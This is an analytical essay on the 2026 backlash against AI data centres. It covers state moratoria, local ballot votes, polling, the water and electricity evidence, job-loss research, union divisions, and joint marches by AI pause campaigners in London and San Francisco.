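| Texas governor's directives | Grid connections, then state permits | When state agencies finish their audits | Issued in August and September |

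Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill for a statewide ban because it made no exception for one project that local people wanted, so local control can also be a reason to oppose a ban.

New York became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed her order on 14 July. She cited bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents, as Reuters reported in *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order exempts permit applications that the state had already judged complete. The legislature's bill goes further and would also put data centres in a separate class of electricity customer and secure benefits for the places that host them, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Campaigners were rallying on 2 December for Hochul to sign it, according to *New York Lawmakers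 Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter" of AI development, but in August 2026 he ordered the grid operator to audit data centre projects before connecting them. In September he extended the freeze to environmental permits, which also affected developers who had planned to generate their own power, as The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) reported. He said data centres should "pay their own way". His conditions did not limit how powerful an AI model a company could train in Texas.

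Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres. He had already frozen approvals, so his defeat is weak evidence of how much the issue affected votes.

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) in The National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has under a thousand people. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026), overstates this, because no state voted as a whole and many places chose something milder than a ban, often a cap of 25 megawatts. But some measures were severe. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can undo it.

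State law often protects projects that already have approval, so these votes will mostly affect later ones. The National Law Review also expects existing data centres to become more valuable as building new ones gets harder, so campaigners who want to hurt the industry may end up helping the companies that own them.

### What opponents say when pollsters ask

In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, 75 percent of Americans opposed data centre development in their community. Other polls found smaller majorities. Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026) reports 56 percent among Texas voters in June, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 55 percent among adults in Ohio. In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 14 percent said they would support a local data centre built for AI projects. The size of the majority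 depends on the place and the question.

People can oppose a nearby data centre without supporting a pause on training, or even a national construction ban. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported on an NBC exit poll that comes closer to connecting these issues, in which 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI and data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence.

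In their own words, people mostly object to the data centres themselves. At the July protests, a young man in Virginia carried a sign reading "We thrive on water not data". In California's Imperial County, Ivan DelSol called it "dystopian" to use so much fresh water for AI. Eva Cardona, who organised a protest in Tyler, Texas, was unusual in that her concern began with the technology. She had been hearing about unregulated AI, and its rapid growth alarmed her.

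Heatmap asked people an open-ended question about why they opposed data centres, and very few gave reasons like those of AI safety campaigners. The blogger Andy Masley concludes from this that the backlash is mostly about data centres rather than AI. That seems right about people's reasons, but the answers are weaker evidence about their other beliefs, because someone asked why she opposes a data centre will naturally talk about data centres, even if she also worries a lot about AI. To learn whether opponents share that worry, Heatmap would have to ask the same people what they think of AI and compare their answers with those of people who don't mind data centres.

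### Masley and the water figures

Masley worries about extinction, so his criticism of the backlash is more interesting than an industry lobbyist's. He wrote about AI's environmental effects for a year and a half and came to think that many of the most popular claims are misleading. He is much less confident in his views on how this affects AI safety.

Masley's main example is an influential news story about a data centre and dry taps. He says the story was about construction, though nearly anyone reading the headline would think the data centre's cooling system had used up the water. He also rejects the popular idea that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. He argues that a prompt uses about as much energy as ten Google searches, which is very little compared with everything else a person does in a day.

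Food & Water Watch's national figure of 720 billion gallons can also mislead, because it is a projection and comparing it with household use leaves out farms and factories. Understanding AI judged that data centres use little water compared with those. But the proposed data centre in Imperial County could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, which by Food & Water Watch's own conversion is the indoor use of about 6,700 households. Residents of this desert county can reasonably ask whether that is the best use of the water, even if the national total is small.

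The December letter blames data centres for most of a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024 but gives no evidence for this. Fuel prices and repairs to old power lines also affect rates.

Campaigners have better evidence for more recent years and particular regions. Wholesale power costs at PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, were $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, 76 percent higher than a year before, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Data Center Protests Spread Across 42 States* (2026). A household using 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $47 more a month if its utility passed on the whole increase. Data centres didn't cause all of that increase, but independent monitors blamed them for a significant part of a separate rise in the price utilities pay to reserve future power.

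Virginia's legislative auditors, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate, found that demand for power in the state could double within ten years, mainly because of data centres, and that this would probably raise costs for other customers (Getlen 2026, *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*). They also credited the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year for the state's economy. Masley thinks that residents who knew all the costs and benefits would usually accept data centres. Perhaps some would, but a resident who has a higher bill and no job at the data centre has a fair reason to refuse.

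The evidence on air pollution is also stronger than that on water. In Memphis, residents who already faced a high risk of cancer objected to the turbines that Elon Musk's xAI used to power its data centre. They began measuring the pollution themselves, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued. The New Republic cites a study that put the health damage from a single data centre in Northern Virginia at $53 million to $99 million a year.

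Companies are partly to blame for the unreliable figures, because residents who can't get a figure from the developer will use one from Facebook. Brookings notes that estimates vary widely because researchers can't get the companies' data, and at one point as few as 28 percent of data centres had answered a compulsory Texas survey of water use.

None of this answers Masley's main objection, which is that people who warn about extinction are already asking the public to believe something very strange, so being caught repeating a false statistic about water would seriously damage their credibility. He adds that, as far as he knows, no AI safety group is repeating one. A campaigner who wants to work with data centre opponents can talk about electricity and air pollution instead, where the evidence supports the opponents' case.

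### Ten hours

Masley thinks stopping data centre construction mostly wouldn't slow AI, because a developer rejected by one county can go to another that wants the tax revenue. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise argues in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* that if one state doesn't build data centres, another will.

Masley quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that none of the blocked data centres get built elsewhere, so the delay would be shorter if some of them did.

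If AI progress slowed in proportion to lost computing power, a halt in a state with 1 percent of new capacity would delay it by about 1 percent of a year, or 88 hours. A delay of only 5 to 10 hours, at most about 0.1 percent of a year, would mean either that the state has a very small share of new capacity or that losing computing power slows progress less than proportionally. The second is plausible, since a company short of chips could keep its training runs going and make customers wait.

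The Texas freeze could matter far more than New York's, if it lasts. New York had only 205 megawatts of large data centres in July, against 7,036 in Texas and 17,378 in Virginia. Developers planned almost 10,000 more megawatts in New York and almost 99,000 more in Texas. In August KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects could face delays, but that the freeze didn't cover many others.

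Masley also argues that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and that as far as he knows no local campaign has blocked one. Most new data centres would be used to answer users' questions. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for the public while the models keep improving, which he considers a bad trade. It could also encourage companies to spread their computers across smaller buildings, making it harder for governments to see who was training what.

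Campaigners' best reply to the objection that local bans can push data centres elsewhere is that this justifies a wider ban. The AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the institute argues that a federal moratorium would be an effective response to such moves.

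Sanders's bill would be much harder for companies to avoid than a county ban. It would stop work at sites already under construction and prevent companies from upgrading existing data centres, so they couldn't easily fill old buildings with new chips. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. Masley says a national moratorium with strict export controls is the main way he could turn out to be wrong.

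Some of the bill's opponents agree that it would work. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier write that "pausing data centers is pausing AI," which they think would be a disaster. They don't really contradict the Manhattan Institute, because they are discussing a national ban and the Institute is discussing a ban in one state.

Local bans could also have a combined effect that Narayanan's estimate doesn't include. The investment newsletter Interconnected was tracking 299 active moratoria of various kinds across the United States and called them a short-term worry for AI investors. If enough lenders share that worry, building anywhere gets more expensive. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told The New Republic that the industry's real fear about New York was "the precedent".

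Masley thinks the industry isn't very worried about the backlash, because it spends only a small share of its revenue fighting it. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the November ballot measures. Both can be true, since an amount far larger than a town campaign's budget may still be a tiny share of Meta's revenue.

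Opponents had blocked or delayed about $286 billion of projects since 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures reported by IBTimes Australia, though delayed projects may still open. Five of the largest companies expected to spend more than twice that, over $600 billion, on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

### Would a building ban take the place of rules on AI models?

Masley also imagines two candidates. One wants strict regulation of AI models to prevent catastrophe, and the other wants to ban data centres. He fears that voters would see the second as tougher on the industry, and that a politician who supported a construction ban would get credit for "doing something about AI" and move on.

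Abbott is a good example of what worries him. The governor's orders dealt with the grid, water and permits, and they let Abbott campaign against unpopular technology companies without proposing any limit on what those companies train. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but that attack doesn't show what Brown would do about superintelligence.

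Sanders is a counterexample. He had already asked for federal approval of AI products in his data centre bill, and six months later he announced the ban on superintelligence. For him, at least, the first bill didn't end interest in a second, but he had been talking about human survival from the start. The risk is greater with politicians who took up data centres because of electricity bills, and there are many more of them.

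Pause campaigners could reduce that risk by asking every politician who opposes a data centre what they would do about AI models. This would annoy some allies, but the campaigners would learn which ones also share their position on training.

### A petition in Pennsylvania and a march in London

The technology founder compared the 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania town's data centre petition with the 300 people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026. Later events make that comparison look even less reliable.

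Campaigns about extinction risk compare fairly well with the data centre campaign when only petitions are counted. More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, although they could live anywhere and the call did not halt any development. The data centre campaign also loses much of its advantage when only protests are counted. On its national day of protest in July, about a dozen people turned up in Atlanta, a dozen in Tyler and 50 in Imperial County, where it was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit. At an average of 50 people, all 142 protests together would have drawn about 7,000. PauseAI's single march in London in November drew about 1,000.

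The London marches weren't only about extinction either. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, 2026) includes a photograph of marchers in London behind a "Pull the plug" banner, with a caption describing a protest against data centres as well as unregulated AI. Some of the 300 people counted against the extinction message may have come because of environmental concerns.

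The people in Atlanta had travelled from small Georgia towns where companies were building some of the state's largest data centres, so their grievance was as local as anyone's in Howell. But nobody in Atlanta was about to vote on their data centres, whereas Howell's planning commission was considering a zoning exemption that the project there needed. If 300 people came to the Howell meeting, that was nearly 4 percent of the township's population. The pending decision probably contributed at least as much to the turnout as the subject did.

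Campaigners for a pause on training can rarely offer supporters a decision like that to influence, because no planning board votes on whether to train a model. The nearest equivalent would be a permit for one of the sites where companies train their most advanced systems, of which Masley estimates there are about a dozen. Masley accepts that restricting one of those sites would matter more than blocking an ordinary data centre. Most of them are far from large numbers of angry neighbours, but xAI's site in Memphis is not.

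## Job loss as the reason to slow AI

Job loss could affect more people than a planned data centre would, since nearly everyone has a job or depends on somebody who does. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* (June 2026) reports a poll of just over 2,500 working-class American voters, in which 73 percent worried that AI would lead to job losses and 62 percent that it would affect them or people close to them. Majorities expected AI to hurt truckers and shop workers as well as designers and office staff. Jobs also came first when Seismic tested messages on Americans, so campaigners have good reason to begin with jobs.

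Fear of job loss is hard to turn into support for a pause on training, because people worried about their jobs usually want something else, such as money, retraining or a say in how their employer uses AI.

### What worried workers ask for

In the same poll, commissioned by Working Families Power, 84 percent supported free training for displaced workers and 79 percent wanted rules that make companies share the gains from AI with their staff. Even the least popular idea, an unemployment fund paid for by taxing large companies that replace workers, had 69 percent support. None of these policies would stop a company from training its next model. A pause might have been popular too, since these voters seem to have liked every idea in the poll, but they would have little reason to prefer it to the others.

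Suppose that existing models will eventually displace 2 million workers and that the next generation would displace another 3 million. A two-year pause on training would give those 3 million two more years in their jobs but wouldn't help the first 2 million. A good unemployment fund would help all 5 million. A union official with time to lobby for only one of these policies would probably choose the fund, unless the pause came with a plan for using the two years.

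Representative Greg Casar has proposed both kinds of remedy in separate bills. In May 2026 he and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes. In September he joined Bernie Sanders in proposing the ban on superintelligence. The two bills are compatible, but the tax raises money only while people use AI, so the workers it helps would have some interest in the industry doing well.

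Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that fear for jobs can turn into support for slowing AI, in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. In November 2023 they asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians what would happen when a firm adopted generative AI, then grouped them by their answers. The largest group, 37.5 percent, thought AI would replace workers' skills, lower wages and benefit only the firms. Another 33.5 percent thought it would make workers better at their jobs. The rest expected little change or didn't know.

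Everyone could then pick up to three policies from a list of ten. People in the first group were more likely than those in the second to choose taxing and regulating AI, and less likely to choose education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues describe the first group as preferring policies that preserve jobs and slow the adoption of technology. This counts against the idea that workers want only compensation.

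Still, slowing adoption is different from pausing training. A tax might persuade an insurance company to keep its claims staff while OpenAI went on building a more capable model. If enough employers delayed adopting AI, AI companies would earn less and might have to train less, but this would be a slow and uncertain way to get a pause. The first group also wanted less immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, so a politician could respond to their fears by restricting immigration and leaving AI policy unchanged.

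### Three speeches by an imaginary politician

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a politician talks about AI and jobs. In October and early November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, each randomly assigned to read one of three short speeches or none.

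The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs, along with policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". It promised to protect workers and foster a "fair and just transition". The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to promote the technology while protecting workers from it.

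Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which made the same three arguments as the speeches. In the table, the first row gives percentages for people who read no speech, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change with a P value below 0.05.

| Speech | Politicians should intervene | Would sign any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
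|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| Optimistic | −2.6* | −3.0* | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3* |
| Balanced | +4.0* | −3.5* | −3.4* | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7* | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

Reading the pessimistic speech raised support for intervention by politicians by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. It didn't detectably increase the share who said they would sign a petition. The estimated increase was about 0.8 points, with a margin of error from a decrease of about 1.7 points to an increase of about 3.3.

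Battiston and colleagues subtitled their paper *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential* and make the same claim in their abstract. In the introduction, they more precisely attribute a drop of about 3 points in willingness to sign to the non-pessimistic speeches, and their tables support this. Willingness did fall by about 2 points on average across all three speeches, but that average includes an optimistic speech that no pause campaigner would give. Someone who read only the abstract might wrongly conclude that warning people about job losses makes them less willing to sign.

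Campaigners have more reason to be wary of acknowledging AI's benefits alongside its risks, at least in the United States. Americans who read the balanced speech became 4.4 points less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, which was about protecting workers.

The pessimistic speech worked best on people over 65, whose willingness to sign the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points. Battiston and colleagues looked at a dozen subgroups, so one or two might stand out by luck, but this increase is probably too large for that. It also fits the American message test, in which older people with adult children responded strongly to messages about jobs. Most people over 65 have no job to lose, and none of the speeches changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so the pessimistic one probably worked by making them worry about other people.

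Almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3 percent, did. The polling company allowed a link to Change.org only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so they couldn't tell whether people who received the pessimistic speech were more likely to sign.

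Even the pessimistic petition asked for much less than a pause. It called for protecting workers and ended with the hope that all citizens would benefit from AI. The researchers also offered nine policies, including a robot tax, a minimum wage and breaking up the biggest technology companies, but none would have slowed AI development. The option for stronger regulation covered privacy, facial recognition and the use of personal data. Most signers wanted to promote AI as well as protect workers from it, so a petition to stop training might well have attracted fewer of them.

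The effects on policy preferences had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. One short speech may not be enough. The speech also ended with a politician promising to deal with the problem, rather than asking for help as a campaigner would, so readers had less reason to act themselves.

For *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran preregistered experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Those who saw a message about AI replacing workers were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments, and reported a greater loss of trust in democracy, than those who saw one about AI creating jobs.

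This is hard to reconcile with Battiston and colleagues' results, in which readers of a pessimistic speech were almost 4 points more willing to sign than readers of an optimistic one. Perhaps people who expect to lose their jobs lose interest in shaping AI but will still sign a petition against it. In LMU Munich's announcement, Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI is not predetermined and that they can shape it through democratic choices. A pause is at least a clear example of such a choice. Research on fear appeals supports similar advice.

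### Showing workers the software

A campaigner could show people AI doing their own work instead of describing its effect on the economy. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig tried this in a study they first wrote up in 2025. They recruited about 6,000 workers in 98 occupations exposed to AI in the United States, Germany and Italy (Gallego 2026, *What if you see it?*). Some watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most common core task in their occupation.

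Workers drew their own conclusions from the video. Some felt more threatened and others more optimistic, perhaps because one accountant might see the software as a replacement and another as a useful assistant. A simple average would partly cancel out these reactions, so the study used principal stratification, a statistical method, to estimate the effect on each group separately.

When the video made workers feel threatened, they became more supportive of AI regulation, taxes on automation, trade protection and codetermination, which gives employees a say in running their company. When it made them more optimistic, they became less supportive. The video mostly affected support for these newer policies rather than for traditional welfare benefits. This is more encouraging for people who want to restrain AI than the polls about retraining, because the threatened workers wanted to control the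 technology as well as cushion its effects. But a campaign that used such a video could also reduce support for regulation, because campaigners can't easily tell in advance who will react in which way.

Threatened workers also felt more warmly towards what Gallego calls backlash parties. Some of those parties might restrict AI, but others might offer tariffs instead, and a campaign that frightens workers can't control which party they turn to.

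People may find generative AI less frightening when they use it than when they only watch it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. This didn't make them feel their jobs were at greater risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology, but they still became more supportive of progressive social policy. People can evidently come to want more government help without becoming more worried about their own jobs or wanting AI to stop.

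The most encouraging result for a campaign that needs people to organise comes from an earlier American experiment on automation, in which Golin and Rauh told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. The information changed the taxes and government payments workers wanted and made them say they were more likely to join a union, but it didn't increase their plans to retrain or change occupation. In Seismic's focus groups, by contrast, people thought it was up to them to retrain. Perhaps a specific number makes the problem seem too big to handle alone. Most of the effect came from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, so a campaigner would need accurate figures that alarmed people.

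### Unions on both sides of the building site

Unions could give a pause campaign the members, money and regular meetings it most lacks. Klandermans found that people are more likely to go to a protest if they know others who are going. But unions exist to get things for their members, and the members disagree about AI.

Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, includes people who see data centres as a source of work and people who think AI will one day take their jobs. North America's Building Trades Unions, one of the federation's biggest members, is among the strongest supporters of data centres. In March 2026 it issued a joint statement with OpenAI, in which Sam Altman said union construction workers were "laying the foundation for the AI economy".

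For some of these workers, the boom follows years of decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania, whose members had seen power plants close, recruited no apprentices for four years but was assembling a class of over 200 by May 2026. Union members do about a third of data centre construction, according to the Prindle Institute (2026). Google says they do most of the construction work on its own data centres.

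Technology companies have encouraged their alliance with unions by paying for training, and unions have backed political candidates who favour data centre construction, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers says its members are "powering the AI Revolution". *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts* describes electricians who regard the work as selling out.

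Critics say the jobs are few and often temporary. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana power company's report that data centres created 100 times fewer jobs than other industries for the same amount of electricity. AI Now adds that well-paid roles often go to electricians who travel from project to project. This is a good argument for a town deciding whether to approve a data centre, but a weaker one for those electricians, because they can work on data centres built elsewhere.

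In *Off Center*, a column for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins accused unions of forgetting "who it is they're fighting for" and compared their position to the AFL-CIO's support for the Vietnam War. That seems unfair to the building trades, because an electricians' union that turned down several years of good work to protect graphic designers would have to justify that decision to its members. The Prindle Institute asks whether an electrician offered such work should care about writers and software developers losing their jobs, and thinks the answer depends on whether unions exist for their own members or for workers in general.

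White-collar unions and professional groups are more worried about replacement, though opposition among educated workers isn't always about jobs. An article on the website of the American Association of University Professors urged workers at the University of Michigan to resist "the unfettered proliferation of generative AI" and join the campaign against a data centre in Ypsilanti. The article goes further than most union demands but objects largely to the university's ties to finance and the military.

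Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that the two sides could still work together. In its view, construction unions are well placed to demand safety, job protection and a share of AI companies' profits because the public has turned against AI. The companies are also short of skilled labour, which gives the unions more bargaining power. Electricians who refused to wire a building until the owner agreed to independent safety tests would have more influence over AI than most petitions do, but they would be risking their own wages for a benefit that mostly goes to other people.

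Pause campaigners who want union support have a reason to keep their demand separate from a moratorium on data centre construction. A construction moratorium would put electricians out of work at once, whereas a pause on training would still let companies build data centres to serve existing models. This difference might not reassure the building trades for long, because companies are building partly to develop more powerful models, and a long pause on training would probably reduce construction.

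### What AI has done to employment so far

Campaigns' claims about job loss also have to be true, and by 2026 the evidence supported only modest ones. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. That is about the usual risk of losing a job for any reason over two years, so if workers were right and these losses came on top of the usual ones, AI would roughly double the risk.

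Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that were more and less exposed to AI and found that changes in job postings and layoffs did not support fears of job loss. They also describe evidence of losses among young and entry-level workers, which a small overall effect can hide. If a firm stops hiring trainees but keeps its current staff, it harms the people it would have hired without laying anyone off.

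Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues offer an explanation for why total employment has changed so little. They found that AI strongly replaced people at particular tasks, which reduced demand for workers in exposed occupations. But firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more people, which offset most of the loss. A copywriter who loses work may still not benefit if the new jobs are in sales.

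*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimated that 94 percent of UK jobs had some exposure to language models by 2023–24, but that only 13 percent were highly exposed and none completely. Demand for labour in exposed occupations had weakened since ChatGPT's release, but interest rates were also rising around then, so AI may not account for all of the decline.

On this evidence, a campaigner can truthfully say that AI already does many tasks people are paid for and may be making it harder to get a first job in some fields, but not that it has caused mass unemployment. "Someone is about to offer your boss software that does your job" seems true of few whole jobs so far, though it may become true of more as the software improves. Studies can't measure the effects of models released after they were published, and employers often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

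A pause would only prevent harm from future models, so the campaigner's argument depends on a forecast of job losses, not just on the trainee who can't find work today. Experts disagree about that forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted dramatic displacement within a few years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest effects over a decade. Acemoglu still signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, so a person can want a pause without expecting AI to take most people's jobs.

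### Josh Hawley, Mark Warner and the missing figures

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat from Virginia, would require the government to collect better figures on AI's effect on jobs. Understanding AI reported that Hawley put Americans losing access to paid work "at the top of the list" of AI's risks.

Voters' fears cross party lines too. In Borwein and colleagues' survey, Americans who thought AI would replace workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 than those who thought it would help them. Canadians who thought AI would replace workers were more likely to vote for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party close to the unions. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in how people on the left and right responded to their speeches.

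Both parties can easily support counting job losses because the count doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. A Republican can use the figures to argue for less immigration, and a Democrat can use them to argue for a tax. Pause campaigners could try to attach a commitment to the count, for example by asking Congress to pause the training of more capable models if AI-related layoffs passed a set level. Workers could then see how the demand related to their jobs, and even a senator who doubted the forecasts could support it.

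However, by the time officials had counted the layoffs, the model responsible would have finished training, and a pause would only stop its successors. Employers would also have a reason to blame layoffs on the economy instead of AI. If the official count stayed low for several years, companies could cite it as evidence that no pause was necessary, even if the danger of losing control of AI had grown.

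## The joint marches and the Freeze AI walkout of 2026

An illustrator who wants to be paid for her pictures can march with someone who expects AI to kill everyone if the demand suits them both. Organisers in Britain and the United States tried several such demands in 2026. Some kept the wording so short that hardly anyone could object, while the organisers of the October walkout tried to offer something to each of their partners.

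### "Slow down" in London

On 28 February, PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The march peaked at about 300 people, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, though Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

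The marchers called on the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, Yeni Şafak reported. Pull the Plug, founded by former film story editor Harry Atkinson and Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken, separately demands legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which groups of ordinary people would hear evidence and decide how AI develops. An assembly might choose a pause, but it might also decide that AI should carry on under better rules. A PauseAI member who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone would find it hard to accept a vote to build it.

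Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global told the crowd that people with very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Some marchers thought people used AI mostly for frivolous things like memes. A musician suggested licensing legitimate uses and forbidding the rest. One of a group of picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Many mentioned data centres and water. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but worried that a future one might turn him into paperclips, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

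They could all say "slow down" because the phrase leaves out what should slow down and by how much. The musician's licences would restrict how people use AI, whereas PauseAI wants companies to stop training more powerful models. A company could therefore delay one release by a month and claim to have done what they all asked.

A short demand also doesn't control what people say on stage. Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and the mood "generic lefty anti-big-tech", Understanding AI reported. He was willing to ally with people he disagreed with, but didn't feel the other group was cooperating with him. Marchers add visible support to every speech as well as to the shared demand, so hosts who want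 Hazelden back would have to agree on the speeches too, or at least on what the speakers leave out.

The two hosts also disagree about tactics. By October, Pull the Plug had about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *Pull the plug*. Its members disrupt events, and that month they unfurled a banner at a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was speaking at a dinner. PauseAI forbids its members from taking direct action, so another joint march could associate it with stunts it does not allow.

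The two groups' views of the danger may be closer than their origins suggest. The woman who filmed the hotel protest, a 28-year-old bartender, had joined Pull the Plug after the Hugging Face hack and Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction.

### A promise that depends on everyone else

The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco on 21 March had a narrower demand. Most of the people Understanding AI's reporter met there were afraid that AI would take over and kill everyone, though several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. Michaël Trazzi, the organiser, told the reporter that he wanted a specific request that the companies' leaders and employees could support, rather than the largest possible protest.

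Trazzi had tried this kind of request in a hunger strike. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters and called on the company to stop its "reckless actions" immediately. He lasted 30 days, and UnHerd reported no response from Anthropic. Trazzi and another protester, Denys Sheremet, held their hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London and asked only that Google stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. They ended it after two and a half weeks for health reasons. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part. He replied, "I think so." He might have given the same answer without the hunger strike, but Trazzi's request was at least one that a journalist could reasonably put to him.

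By July, Stop the AI Race had condensed this into a one-sentence demand that every major laboratory's chief executive "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the demand because companies could conceivably meet it, and would not have joined a march about "AI BAD".

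About 350 people took part in that march, according to *San Francisco*, a report on the German news site rf-news. PauseAI and Stop AI were among the organisations behind it, and many marchers were worried about jobs because local technology companies had recently laid people off. The narrow demand for a conditional pause evidently appealed to people with different aims. Someone who wanted the companies to stop for good could support it as a first step, and a programmer could support it to gain time to find other work.

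Working with Stop AI carried some risk for the other groups. Its founders had wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI rules out, and earlier protests outside OpenAI had ended in arrests. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over a threat that a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The July march was peaceful, and police closed streets for it.

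A chief executive can easily make the promise demanded in July, because its condition lets the company go on training for as long as one rival holds out. Sloan quoted a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it expected that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This was very close to what the marchers wanted, but nobody had yet built a system for checking whether developers had complied. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI company heads called for a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Once campaigners have been given something like the public commitment they asked for, they have to decide what to ask for next.

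On 14 November, Stop the AI Race turned to governments. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI and called for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, a few days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Enikos. A treaty would address the problem of a rival that refuses to stop. But it would also move the decision from companies whose employees walk past the protest to two presidents across the Pacific, and it would do little for people who marched in July because of layoffs.

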